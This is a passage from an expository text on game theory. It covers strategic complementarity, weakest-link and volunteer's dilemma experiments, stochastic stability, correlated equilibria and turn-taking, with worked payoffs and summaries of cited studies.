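For example, suppose two partners each choose an effort between 0 and 2, and a partner who puts in x while the other puts in y gets x(1 + y) − x². The best reply is (1 + y)/2, which rises with y. Even if the other partner puts in 2, the best reply is only 1.5, so no sensible partner goes above 1.5. A partner who realizes this will not go above 1.25, then 1.125, and so on down toward 1. The same reasoning rules out efforts below 0.5, then below 0.75, and so on up toward 1. Since both sequences converge to 1, the only equilibrium is for both partners to choose 1, and any adaptive learner ends up there.

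Complementarity also magnifies the effect of incentives. Suppose the return changes to x(1.2 + y) − x². If the other partner's effort stayed at 1, the best reply would rise only from 1 to 1.1. But each partner's extra effort encourages the other, so the equilibrium rises to 1.2. Milgrom and Roberts prove that raising the return on higher actions in this way never lowers either the highest or the lowest equilibrium.

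If every player also benefits when the others choose higher actions, the highest equilibrium is the best one for all of them and the lowest is the worst. The best equilibrium may still fall short of the best outcome. In the first version of the example, each partner gets 1 in equilibrium, but both would get 2 at full effort. Full effort isn't an equilibrium, because either partner could then cut effort to 1.5 and get 2.25. The equilibrium that is best for the players also may not be best for other people. Milgrom and Roberts note that when firms compete on price, they all prefer the equilibrium with the highest prices. Their customers presumably prefer lower ones.

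The theorem is much less useful in the Stag Hunt. Both hunters hunt hare in the lowest equilibrium and stag in the highest, so the bounds exclude nothing. Learning may not reach either equilibrium. Suppose one hunter starts with stag and the other with hare, and each then plays the best reply to the other's last choice. They swap actions every round forever and average 1.5 each, less than if they both hunted hare.

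Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, point out that the order of the actions is partly the modeller's choice. In a two-player game of substitutes, such as Chicken, reversing the order for one player makes the game supermodular. Under the new order, the highest and lowest equilibria are the two in which one player cooperates and the other defects. Complementarity in this weak sense therefore predicts little without more structure. Whether actions are complements is an empirical question, and the answer can differ within a single industry. They cite a study of Belgian manufacturers in which large firms' prices responded strongly to rivals' prices, while small firms' prices did not.

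### The weakest link

Many joint tasks go only as well as their worst-performed part. In the minimum-effort game, also called the weakest-link game, each player chooses an effort and the lowest effort in the group determines what everyone receives. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had students play it for money without talking to one another. Each student chose a whole number from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

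0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort) + 0.60.

| Own effort | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| **4** | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| **1** | – | – | 0.70 |

Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. A player who alone goes one step higher pays 10 cents more without raising the minimum, while one who goes a step lower saves 10 cents but loses 20 because the minimum falls. There are therefore seven equilibria, and players earn nearly twice as much in the one at 7 as in the one at 1.

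To see the effect of group size, suppose the other players choose only between 1 and 7. Choosing 7 is then better than choosing 1 if the probability that they all choose 7 is above 50 per cent. In a pair, this means the one partner must choose 7 with probability above 50 per cent. In a group of 16, if the others choose independently, each of the fifteen must choose 7 with probability above 95 per cent.

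The students played several versions in sequence. Crawford gives the results.

| Version, in order of play | Cost per unit of effort | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 14 to 16 | $0.10 | 72% reached the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| The same groups | none | 96% reached the highest effort by the fifth round |
| The same groups | $0.10 | 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
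| Fixed pairs | $0.10 | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |
| Pairs that changed each round | $0.10 | No clear trend |

When effort was free, choosing 7 could not lose money, and nearly everyone chose it. This is good evidence that the students understood the payoffs and that uncertainty about each other drove efforts down in the other large-group rounds. The high efforts didn't last once effort cost money again. One reason may be that players often couldn't tell how many others had chosen 7. The experimenters usually announced only the minimum, and if each player chooses 7 with probability 0.96, a group of 16 will contain at least one lower choice about half the time.

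The pairs differed from the large groups in more than size. A student in a fixed pair could try a high effort for a few rounds, hoping the partner would follow, which makes little sense with a new partner each time. In the changing pairs, small size alone prevented the collapse but didn't raise effort to 7. The fixed pairs' success is still impressive, since these students had just seen effort collapse twice in the large groups.

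The same team also ran a game in which a player's earnings depended on the group's median effort and fell as the player's own effort moved away from it. In the standard version, each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7, as before, and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. According to Crawford, efforts in groups of nine settled at the first round's median and stayed there. One cautious player can lower a minimum but usually has little effect on a median. This suggests that large groups can maintain a good equilibrium when a single low choice can't bring everyone down, although they may get stuck at a mediocre one.

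Later experimenters found ways to get large groups to choose high effort. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Roberto Weber (2006) started with small groups, which coordinate more easily, and slowly added newcomers who knew the group's history. Some of the resulting large groups kept their effort high, unlike groups that had started large. In another experiment, two groups competed. The group with the higher minimum effort earned the amounts in the payoff table, and the other earned nothing. Minimum efforts were higher than in groups playing alone. This competition changes the payoffs as well as the expectations, because an effort of 1 no longer guarantees 70 cents. Some experimental economists now believe that coordination failure is the exception, in and outside the laboratory. The original large groups seem close to a worst case, since they began at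 full size, could not talk, and learned little about each other beyond the minimum effort.

### When only some of the group must take part

David Hume, also quoted by Long, observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, but a thousand people could hardly do so. But most group tasks don't need every member. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2008) describes lionesses in Namibia that drive prey from the sides toward others waiting in the centre. Two lionesses are too few for this hunt, three can manage it, and four do better.

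One N-player version of the Stag Hunt adds a threshold to the linear public goods game. Each contribution costs the contributor c. If at least M players contribute, the total is multiplied by F and shared equally among all N players. Otherwise, nobody receives a share.

Let K be the number of other players who contribute. If K is M or more, one more contribution returns F/N for each unit it costs, as in the linear game. If K is exactly M − 1, the contribution gets the group over the threshold and releases the benefit of all M contributions, so it returns M times as much. If K is smaller, it returns nothing. Contributing therefore pays on average when

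(F/N) × [Pr(K ≥ M) + M × Pr(K = M − 1)] > 1.

For two players who are both needed, this simplifies to Fx > 1, where x is the share of contributors in the population from which groups form. With F = 1.5, the tipping point is 2/3, the same as for the two hunters.

In groups of four with F = 5, contributing gives a higher payoff than not contributing once about 18 per cent of the population contributes, if the task needs two contributors. This tipping point rises to 36 per cent if the task needs three contributors and 58 per cent if it needs all four. A higher threshold makes each contributor more valuable when the group just reaches it, but it also makes reaching it less likely, and the second effect is stronger here.

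The next table shows what happens in larger groups when F grows with N, so that F/N stays at 1.25.

| Group size | Tipping point if half must contribute | Tipping point if all must contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.82 |

The tipping point rises with group size even though cooperation becomes more rewarding. If everyone contributes, each player's net gain is 4c in a group of four and 19c in a group of sixteen.

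When F is below N, a player who contributes beyond the threshold gets back less than they put in. If the task also needs fewer than all N players, there may be a second interior equilibrium above the tipping point, a stable mixture of contributors and free riders like the one in the three-player threshold game described earlier. If F is too small, contributors are at a disadvantage at every x. These results assume a very large population. Pacheco and colleagues also study small populations, in which players tend to copy others who earn more. With groups of ten, a threshold of five and F = 12, contributors are always at a disadvantage in a population of ten, where everyone is in one group. In a population of 20, they have the advantage only when about half the population contributes. In a population of 40, the usual tipping point returns.

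### Why rare mistakes favour hare

If players never make mistakes, the equilibrium a population reaches depends on which side of the tipping point it starts on, and the theory doesn't explain where it starts. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Peyton Young, 1993) removed this dependence by letting players occasionally make mistakes. Enough simultaneous mistakes can move a population from one equilibrium to the other, so over a long enough period it visits both. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become extremely rare.

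Suppose 30 hunters all play with one another every round. Each plays the best reply to what the other 29 did last time, but with probability ε chooses the wrong action. If all 30 hunt stag and ten of them err, each of the remaining 20 sees only 19 of the other 29 hunting stag. This is just under two-thirds, so they switch to hare, and soon everyone hunts hare. If all 30 hunt hare, 21 must err in the same round before stag hunting can take over.

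With ε = 0.1, ten or more mistakes happen about once in 2,200 rounds, while 21 or more happen about once in 170 trillion. The population therefore spends almost all its time hunting hare. Lowering ε increases the ratio between these two probabilities, because each additional required mistake multiplies the probability by roughly ε.

In a large population, leaving the hare equilibrium takes mistakes by about two-thirds of the players, which is the tipping point, while leaving the stag equilibrium takes mistakes by about one-third. The equilibrium that takes more mistakes to leave, here hare, is stochastically stable. In two-player games with two actions, this is always the risk-dominant equilibrium. The reward for cooperating matters only through its effect on the tipping point. If the stag were worth 6 to each hunter, the population would spend most of its time hunting stag.

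The argument assumes that mistakes are equally common at both equilibria, but people might experiment less when things are going well. If hunters made mistakes with probability 0.001 at the stag equilibrium and 0.1 at the hare equilibrium, the stag equilibrium would prevail in the long run, because the ten rare mistakes needed to leave it are less likely than the 21 common ones needed to leave the hare equilibrium. But if people avoid mistakes that reduce their payoff more, the advantage of hare grows, since a lone mistake reduces a hunter's payoff by 2 at the hare equilibrium and by 1 at the stag equilibrium.

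### Waiting times, neighbours and partners

Reaching the stochastically stable equilibrium can take a very long time. With 300 hunters instead of 30 and ε still at 0.1, leaving the stag equilibrium takes 100 simultaneous mistakes, which happen about once in 10²⁷ rounds. In practice, a large population that starts out hunting stag will keep doing so. Its history is therefore a much better guide to its behavior than stochastic stability is.

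Glenn Ellison's *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) showed that a population can shift to hunting hare quickly if people interact only with their neighbours. Suppose 300 hunters stand in a ring and each plays with the person on either side. A hunter with one neighbour hunting stag and one hunting hare gets 4 from stag and 5 from hare, so chooses hare. If two adjacent hunters switch to hare by mistake, both keep hunting it, and hare spreads by one hunter on each side every round until everyone is hunting it after about 150 rounds. Even if hunters make only one mistake in every hundred choices, such a pair appears about once in 33 rounds. Local interaction therefore makes the prediction of hare more relevant, although the prediction depends on how the hunters learn.

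Suppose the ring and payoffs stay the same, but the hunters copy instead of calculating. Each still plays with one neighbour on either side, but now compares their own earnings with those of the two nearest hunters on each side and copies whoever earned the most. Three adjacent stag hunters are now enough to convert the ring. The one in the middle earns 8, while nobody hunting hare earns more than 5, so the nearest hare hunters switch and the group of stag hunters grows by one at each end every round. If two adjacent hunters in a ring of stag hunters turn to hare, they now switch back because they can see others earning 8.

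Choice of partners can also favour stag. Suppose a stag hunter finds another stag hunter on purpose with probability r and otherwise meets someone at random, while hare hunters meet stag hunters only through those random encounters. If a share x of the population hunts stag, stag does better when

4r + 3(1 − r)x > 2.

At r = 0, the tipping point is the usual 2/3. At r = 0.2, it falls to 1/2, and above r = 0.5 even a few stag hunters do better than the hare hunters around them. This works only if stag hunters can recognize each other and avoid hare hunters, who prefer to be matched with stag hunters because they then get 3 instead of 2.

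Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004) treats local imitation and choice of partners as two ways for a population to move from hunting hare to hunting stag. In its simulations of partner choice, stag hunters find each other, prosper and attract imitators if players change partners more readily than they change what they hunt, but most early stag hunters switch to hare before finding one another if the reverse is true.

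## When one contributor is enough

In a Stag Hunt, a player who becomes more confident that others will contribute is more willing to contribute too. When actions are substitutes, the same confidence makes the player less willing, because a contribution is worth less if somebody else is already making one. Each player would do the job alone if necessary but would rather leave it to another. The job may then go undone, or several players may do what one could have done.

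### Two drivers and a snowdrift

In the Snowdrift version of Chicken, a drift blocks the road between two drivers, and each can dig or wait in the car. Clearing the road is worth b to both. The digging costs c in total, and the drivers split the cost if both dig. With b = 4 and c = 2, each driver's payoffs are:

| | Other digs | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Dig** | R = b − c/2 = 3 | S = b − c = 2 |
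| **Wait** | T = b = 4 | P = 0 |

In each of the two equilibria without randomization, one driver digs and the other waits, but nothing in the game determines who does which. A driver who could visibly commit to waiting would force the other to dig. If neither can, and they have no other way to decide who digs, a natural alternative is an equilibrium in which both use the same strategy.

Suppose the other driver digs with probability x. Digging earns b − c, plus a saving of c/2 whenever the other digs too, while waiting earns b whenever the other digs. The two are equal when b − c + xc/2 = xb, which gives

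x = (2b − 2c)/(2b − c).

For b = 4 and c = 2, this is 2/3. In a large population that meets in random pairs, this mixture is stable, like the one in the earlier Chicken example. Each driver averages 2.67, compared with 3 if both always dug. The pair gets 6 in total whether one digs or both do, so the loss comes entirely from the one in nine meetings where neither digs. Doebeli and Hauert note that the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma if c lies between b and 2b, because digging alone is then not worthwhile.

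### The Volunteer's Dilemma

Only one person needs to call the fire brigade, and unlike with digging, a second person's help doesn't reduce the first's effort. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models such tasks. Each of N players receives b if at least one of them volunteers, and every volunteer bears the full cost c, which is less than b. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (Archetti, 2009) gives a version in which N prisoners each serve ten years in jail if nobody confesses. If one confesses, that prisoner serves one year and the rest go free. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, no action is dominant, because a prisoner does better by confessing only if all the others stay silent.

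Any arrangement with exactly one volunteer is an equilibrium, so there are N of them, and again nothing selects the volunteer. Suppose instead that every player abstains with the same probability q. Volunteering earns b − c for certain. Abstaining earns b unless all N − 1 others also abstain, or b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. The two are equal when q^(N−1) = c/b, so

q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

The probability that nobody volunteers is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The next table uses c/b = 0.25.

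| Group size | Chance that each player volunteers | Average number of volunteers | Chance that nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 1.50 | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 1.50 | 13% |
| 10 | 14% | 1.43 | 21% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 1.39 | 25% |

In a larger group, each player volunteers less often, and the group as a whole is more likely to fail. A player is willing to randomize only if the probability that all the others abstain is exactly c/b, whatever the size of the group. The group fails when all the others abstain and that player does too, and that player's probability of abstaining rises with N.

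Diekmann points out that this equilibrium yields very little. Each player averages b − c, which any of them could secure by always volunteering. With b = 4 and c = 1, ten players average 30 in total, compared with 39 if exactly one volunteered. Of the 9 they lose, about 8.4 comes from occasions when nobody volunteers and only 0.6 from surplus volunteers. With two players, slightly more than half of the loss comes from both volunteering.

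Archetti concludes from the formula that making failure more harmful can make it less likely. If the harm each player suffers when nobody acts rises from 4 to 10, the chance of failure in a group of ten falls from 21 to 8 per cent. The players are no worse off on average, because in equilibrium each expects the same payoff as someone who always volunteers, and that payoff doesn't depend on the harm from failure.

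Concern for the other players reduces the risk that nobody acts but does not remove it. Archetti gives each player a stake r in the other players' payoffs, which for animals is their genetic relatedness. With r = 0.5 and c/b = 0.25, the risk rises from 2.8 per cent in a pair to 4.6 per cent in a group of four, but falls to 0.5 per cent in a group of a hundred, where a volunteer helps 99 relatives at once.

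### What people do

In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people play the game once for money. If at least one person volunteered, everyone in the group received 10 euros, and each volunteer paid either 5 or 8 euros. The table compares the share who volunteered with the equilibrium prediction.

| Group size | Cost €5: predicted | Cost €5: observed | Cost €8: predicted | Cost €8: observed |
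|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 11% | 20% |
| 15 | 4.8% | 20% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 39 | 1.8% | 23% | 0.6% | 23% |
| About 100 | 0.7% | 21% | 0.2% | 18% |

The prediction was accurate for groups of three at the lower cost and much too low for large groups. At the lower cost, 67 per cent of the groups of three had a volunteer, and at the higher cost 41 per cent did, but every larger group had at least one. There was one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost. Having so few large groups matters little for this result, because if a fifth of people volunteer, a group of a hundred will almost certainly include a volunteer.

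In the largest low-cost group, about 22 people each paid 5 euros for something that one of them could have provided. The members still earned nearly 9 euros on average, compared with 5 in equilibrium. These groups lost only through duplicate contributions, whereas the theory predicts that large groups lose mainly because nobody contributes. Franzen (1995) earlier tested groups of 2 to 101 people in *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action*. Those participants also volunteered more often than predicted, and the rate of volunteering did not fall steadily with group size.

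*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) used groups of 2 to 12 with c/b = 0.25 and repeated the game 20 times, which gave people a chance to learn to hold back. As predicted, people volunteered less often in larger groups, but larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer.

Their explanation is that people choose with some error. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose the better action more often but not always, and they expect the same of others. In the usual version, a player volunteers with probability

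1/(1 + e^(−λd)),

where d is how much more volunteering earns on average than abstaining, and λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the player tosses a coin, and as λ grows the choices approach a Nash equilibrium. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, stress that costly errors are rarer than cheap ones under this rule. A reanalysis of the experiment, *Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, puts λ at about 11, in a game where everyone gets 1 point if somebody volunteers. A player who would lose 0.1 points on average by volunteering then does so about a quarter of the time. The noisy rates below come from this fitted model, so they are not raw observations.

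| Group size | Each volunteers: Nash | Each volunteers: noisy | Nobody volunteers: Nash | Nobody volunteers: noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Errors move every volunteering rate toward one half. This lowers the rate in pairs and raises it in large groups, where even a small increase per person makes it much less likely that nobody volunteers.

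Error is only part of the explanation, since individuals in the experiment differed from one another more than equally error-prone players would. *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) reports similar differences in an experiment where one participant lost money over time until a bystander paid to stop the loss. Most people helped at once when they were the only bystander, but they tended to wait several seconds when there were two bystanders and longer when there were four. The delay suggests they were hoping someone else would pay, since a person who only felt less responsible would have no reason to help late. Yet victims with more bystanders got help sooner and more often. About 30 per cent of participants never helped. If groups form at random, the chance that a victim has only such bystanders is 30 per cent with one bystander, 9 per cent with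 two and under 1 per cent with four.

*Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) derives a similar split, between people who always volunteer and people who never do, from a dislike of uncertain odds. The experiments can't show how much of the extra volunteering comes from error, generosity or caution. Any of these would help a large group get the benefit, since only one person has to volunteer, whereas in the weakest-link game one unusual player is enough to lower everyone's earnings. The pessimistic prediction for large Volunteer's Dilemmas probably fits best when the players are all alike and rarely make mistakes, as might be true of identical copies of a selfish program.

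### When the task needs several volunteers

Now suppose that everyone receives b only if at least k of the N players contribute. A contribution changes the outcome only if exactly k − 1 of the others contribute. If each contributes with probability x, contributing pays on average when

C(N−1, k−1) × x^(k−1) × (1 − x)^(N−k) > c/b,

where C(N−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 contributors from the N − 1 others. The earlier three-player threshold game is the case with k = 2.

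Archetti and Scheuring examine a group of 20 that needs ten contributors, with a cost of 5 per cent of the benefit. The two sides of the inequality are equal at x = 0.30, the tipping point, and at x = 0.65, a stable mixture in which the group has 13 contributors on average and succeeds about 95 per cent of the time.

Free riders earn no more than contributors at that point, so they do not take over. They save the cost of contributing, but their groups are less likely to reach ten contributors, and the average loss from this equals the cost saved. If contributors became more common, the chance that one more was needed would fall below 5 per cent and favour free riding, while a slight drop in their numbers would raise it above 5 per cent and favour contributing. Contributors and free riders can therefore coexist without repeated play, punishment or any tendency for contributors to meet each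 other. However, the population must start above the tipping point, and if the cost exceeds about 18 per cent of the benefit, contributions collapse unless everyone contributes at the start.

If one contributor is enough, the tipping point disappears but the stable mixture remains. With ten players and c/b = 0.25, 14 per cent volunteer in that mixture. If the task instead needs everyone, the same values give a tipping point at 86 per cent volunteering and no stable mixture, as in a Stag Hunt.

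Archetti points out that a contribution can be wasted because too few others contribute or because enough already have. If one volunteer is enough, the only risk is that others volunteer too, and if the task needs everyone, the only risk is that someone doesn't contribute. Groups do worst when the required number is in between, where both risks are present. A player may hold back for fear that the group will fall short or in the hope that it will succeed anyway, so news that others are contributing can either encourage or discourage them.

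Few real tasks have a threshold this sharp, but Archetti and Scheuring find that S-shaped benefit curves produce nearly the same mixed equilibria unless they are close to straight lines.

### A shared signal

Players who randomize independently can't rule out both inaction and duplication, because volunteering less often makes surplus volunteers rarer but inaction more likely. A public lottery that names one volunteer avoids both problems. The named player volunteers because nobody else will, and the others abstain because the named player will act. With b = 4 and c = 1, ten players average 3.9 each with the lottery, compared with 3 in the mixed equilibrium. Taking turns works the same way if everyone knows the order in advance. For the two drivers in the snow, a coin toss yields an average of 3 each, the most they can both average.

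The economist Robert Aumann generalized this idea in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by disobeying as long as the others obey. The usual version of his Chicken example has these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 6 | S = 2 |
| **Defect** | T = 7 | P = 0 |

If the players randomize independently, each cooperates with probability 2/3 and earns 4.67 on average. A public coin toss that decides who defects gives them an average of only 4.5 each. The coin toss prevents mutual defection, but it also rules out mutual cooperation, which earns the pair 12 in total instead of 9.

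A private signal can do better. Suppose a mediator draws one of three equally likely cards with these instructions: both players cooperate, player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects, or player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. The mediator tells each player only their own instruction.

A player told to defect knows that the other has been told to cooperate, and obeys because defecting earns 7 and cooperating earns 6. A player told to cooperate thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Cooperating then earns 4 on average and defecting 3.5, so this player also obeys. Each player earns (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average. The mediator can raise this average to 5.25 by drawing the card for mutual cooperation half the time. If that card came up more often, a player told to cooperate would defect, because the other would be likely enough to cooperate that defecting would earn more.

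The players can know the cards and their probabilities, but a player told to cooperate must not learn the other's instruction. If each knew that both had been told to cooperate, each would want to defect to get the payoff of 7. In the Stag Hunt, a recommendation that both hunt stag can be public, because a hunter who is sure the other will cooperate does best by cooperating too.

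## Benefits that cannot be divided

A lottery can determine which one person does a job that everybody would rather leave to someone else, or who gets something that everybody wants but only one party can have, such as a vacant post or a donated kidney. A group may also face a joint choice with no middle option. For example, two firms can both adopt one technical standard or both adopt the other, but half of each is useless to them. In these cases the parties may all want to cooperate and still fail because they cannot split the gain evenly.

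### A joint choice with no middle option

In the earlier Battle of the Sexes, two friends wanted to go out together but preferred different events. Suppose now that going alone is worth nothing. Each friend either insists on their own favourite or gives way. If exactly one insists, they go out together, and the friend who insisted gets h while the other gets l, where h > l > 0. If both insist or both give way, they end up at different events. The row player's payoffs are:

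| | Other insists | Other gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Insist** | 0 | h |
| **Give way** | l | 0 |

There are two equilibria without randomization, and each friend prefers a different one. If the friends can't talk and nothing distinguishes them, the natural prediction is the equilibrium in which both insist with the same probability q. Insisting earns (1 − q)h on average and giving way earns ql. The two are equal when

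q = h/(h + l),

and each friend then averages hl/(h + l).

With h = 2 and l = 1, each player insists on their favourite two-thirds of the time and gets an average payoff of only 2/3. They spend the evening apart in five cases out of nine. If they always went out together and each got their favourite half the time, they would each average 1.5.

The equilibrium payoff is always below l, so both friends do worse than someone who always goes to the less preferred event with company. Raising h hardly helps. If h rises to 10, each friend insists ten times out of eleven and averages 0.91, although perfect coordination would give them 5.5 each. *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems* (Lau and Mui, 2005) calls the ratio h/l the degree of conflict. This ratio alone determines how often the friends insist, so doubling both payoffs does not change their behavior.

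A prize that only one party can hold is a harder case, because the party that gives way gets nothing. Suppose two claimants also get nothing if both claim the prize. Giving way is then never better than claiming, and the formula for q gives 1, so both claim and get nothing. If a clash instead leaves each claimant worse off than getting nothing, giving way becomes the better reply to a claim, and the game is a form of Chicken.

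### Lotteries, payments and turns

The friends could toss a coin to choose the event, which gives each an average of 1.5. Nobody has to enforce the result, because the loser gets 1 by accepting it and 0 by refusing. The coin toss is a correlated equilibrium, like the lottery among volunteers. But the friends need a random device that both trust. Two computer programs could make one by each choosing a random 0 or 1 and sealing it. They then open both, and player 1 wins if the digits match. As long as neither can see the other's digit before choosing, either program can guarantee even odds by choosing at random. A lottery equalizes only the chances, since one friend still ends up with 2 and the other with 1.

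A side payment can equalize the two friends' payoffs. If the friend who gets their favourite event pays the other 0.5, each has 1.5 for certain. This requires something divisible that both value, such as money, and the payer has to keep the promise to pay, which may require a contract.

Payments can also direct a prize to whoever values it most. Suppose a single office is worth 8 to one colleague and 4 to another. An even lottery gives them 4 and 2 on average. If the first colleague takes the office and pays the other 3, they get 5 and 3, so both prefer this to the lottery. They can set the price themselves if one colleague names it and the other chooses whether to pay it and take the office or receive it and give the office up. Each can then secure at least half of what the office is worth to them, the one who names the price by setting it at half their own valuation, and the other by choosing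 the option that is better for them.

Taking turns needs neither a random device nor money, but the prize must come round again or be something that one party can hand to the other. Two neighbours can share a parking space by using it in alternate weeks, which they could not do with a kidney. They must also care enough about the future. If the friends alternate and δ is the weight they put on the next round, the values per round are

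(h + δl)/(1 + δ) for the friend who goes first, and (l + δh)/(1 + δ) for the other.

With h = 2, l = 1 and δ = 0.9, taking turns gives the two friends discounted average payoffs of 1.53 and 1.47. At δ = 0.1, the payoffs are 1.91 and 1.09, which is nearly as unequal as letting one friend choose every time.

### Starting to take turns without talking

Two players who would both like to alternate still have to settle who goes first. Lau and Mui analyse a strategy that does this without any communication:

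1. In the first round, each player independently insists with probability p.
2. If both insist or both give way, they randomize again in the next round.
3. Once exactly one has insisted, each player copies what the other did in the previous round, so they alternate from then on.
4. If anyone breaks the pattern, both return permanently to the one-shot equilibrium and insist with probability h/(h + l) in every round.

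Let W be the value per round to a player who is still randomizing. The players separate with probability 2p(1 − p), and each is then equally likely to have the first good turn, so the two alternating values average (h + l)/2. Otherwise they try again a round later. This gives

W = p(1 − p)(h + l) / (1 − δ[p² + (1 − p)²]).

In equilibrium, p must make insisting and giving way equally good. Writing θ for h/l, Lau and Mui show that exactly one value does so:

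p = [√((1 + 2δ + θ)² + 4δ(θ − 1)(δ + θ)) − (1 + 2δ + θ)] / [2δ(θ − 1)].

For h = 2, l = 1 and δ = 0.9, the probability of insisting is (√33.48 − 4.8)/1.8, or about 0.55, and the expected payoff W is about 1.36. Insisting and giving way earn the same at these values. A player who insists has to try again if the other also insists, and otherwise gets the first good turn, which gives 0.548 × 0.9 × 1.361 + 0.452 × 1.526 = 1.36. A player who gives way gets the second good turn if the other insists, and otherwise has to try again, which gives 0.548 × 1.474 + 0.452 × 0.9 × 1.361 = 1.36.

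The players are therefore twice as well off as in the one-shot equilibrium and lose only 0.14 compared with perfect coordination. They separate in about half of the rounds in which they randomize, so they waste one round on average. Most of the gain comes from keeping to the pattern once they have found it. Even if they still insisted two-thirds of the time while randomizing, W would be 1.33. The lower rate of insisting matters more when the conflict is sharper. With h = 10, the rate falls from 0.91 to 0.61 and the value is 4.95, compared with 3.65 at the one-shot rate. Players insist less because losing the first round now means waiting just one round for a good turn.

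Lau and Mui also compare schedules in which each player gets the better outcome for several rounds in a row. Players receive the highest payoffs when they alternate every round, because longer turns make going first more valuable and so encourage them to insist on it.

The threat of punishment matters little in this game, because a player who insists out of turn meets a partner who is also insisting and immediately gets 0 instead of 1. Alternation is therefore an equilibrium at any positive δ. The threat matters more when insisting is the better choice even against a partner who insists. Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, use the example of two fishermen who choose between a good spot and a bad one and split the catch if they pick the same spot. If the good spot is worth 6 and the bad one 2, half of the good spot is worth more than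 all of the bad one. Both fishermen go to the good spot and get 3 each, although separating would give them 8 in total.

The fishermen can still take turns, but only if they are patient enough. Suppose that after any breach, both go to the good spot forever. The one whose turn it is to take the bad spot gets (2 + 6δ)/(1 + δ) per round by complying and 3 by refusing, so δ must be at least 1/3. A milder punishment, such as going back to randomizing, requires more patience. Lau and Mui cite a report of fishermen in Turkey who rotate fishing spots, and similar schemes for irrigation water in Spain and the Philippines. Those communities can agree on a rotation by talking instead of finding one by trial and error, but their members still need a reason to keep to it.

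### What people do

In one-shot experiments, people coordinate about as badly as the mixed equilibrium predicts. Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, report that earlier experiments found miscoordination rates as high as 60 per cent. The equilibrium predicts 56 per cent if h is twice l and 62.5 per cent if it is three times l. People coordinate much better when the game is repeated. In one study that Romero and Zhang cite, players with equal stakes took turns in more than 80 per cent of repeated games. When Romero and Zhang made one player's prize two to five times as valuable as the other's, fewer than half of the pairs settled on a stable way of sharing, partly because the players disagreed about what was fair.

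It also helps if players can see each other move. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, used a game called the Battle of the Exes. *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions* retells the story: a separated couple take their coffee break at the same time and want to avoid each other, but only one of the two nearby coffee shops is any good. If going to the better shop counts as insisting, the payoffs are the same as the two friends'. Some pairs chose simultaneously, while others moved in real time and could react to each other within a round. The real-time pairs earned more in total and shared it more equally.

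Hawkins and Goldstone also varied the difference between the two payoffs. Among pairs who moved in real time, a larger difference led to more stable patterns from round to round. They argue that players with little at stake can sort things out "on the fly", while larger stakes push them to form lasting expectations. *Disagreeing to Agree*, an article from Goldstone's laboratory, goes further and suggests that early contention gives people the motivation and insight to start alternating. This is plausible, but the experiment varied stakes and timing rather than contention, so it is weaker evidence for this claim.

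Alternation doesn't account for how much the prize is worth to each player in a given round. With a cutoff strategy, a player claims the prize only when it is worth a lot to them. *Which Way to Cooperate* (Kaplan and Ruffle, 2011) compares the two strategies in an 80-round game. In every round, each member of a fixed pair privately drew a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to enter. A player who entered earned their number if their partner stayed out, and a third of it if their partner also entered. A player who stayed out earned nothing. Entering is the dominant choice, so the game is closer to the fishermen's than to the friends'.

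The best symmetric cutoff is to enter on 3, 4 or 5. One player then enters alone 48 per cent of the time and earns 4 on average. Both enter 36 per cent of the time and earn an average of 8/3 between them. The pair therefore earns an average of 2.88 per round. In other sessions, Kaplan and Ruffle added 100 to every number, which made the draws nearly equal in value.

| Numbers drawn | Pair earns by alternating | Pair earns with best cutoff | Pair earns if both always enter | Who alternated |
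|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 2.88 | 2 | 3 of 62 pairs |
| 101 to 105 | 103 | 77.28 | 68.67 | 64% to 73% of players |

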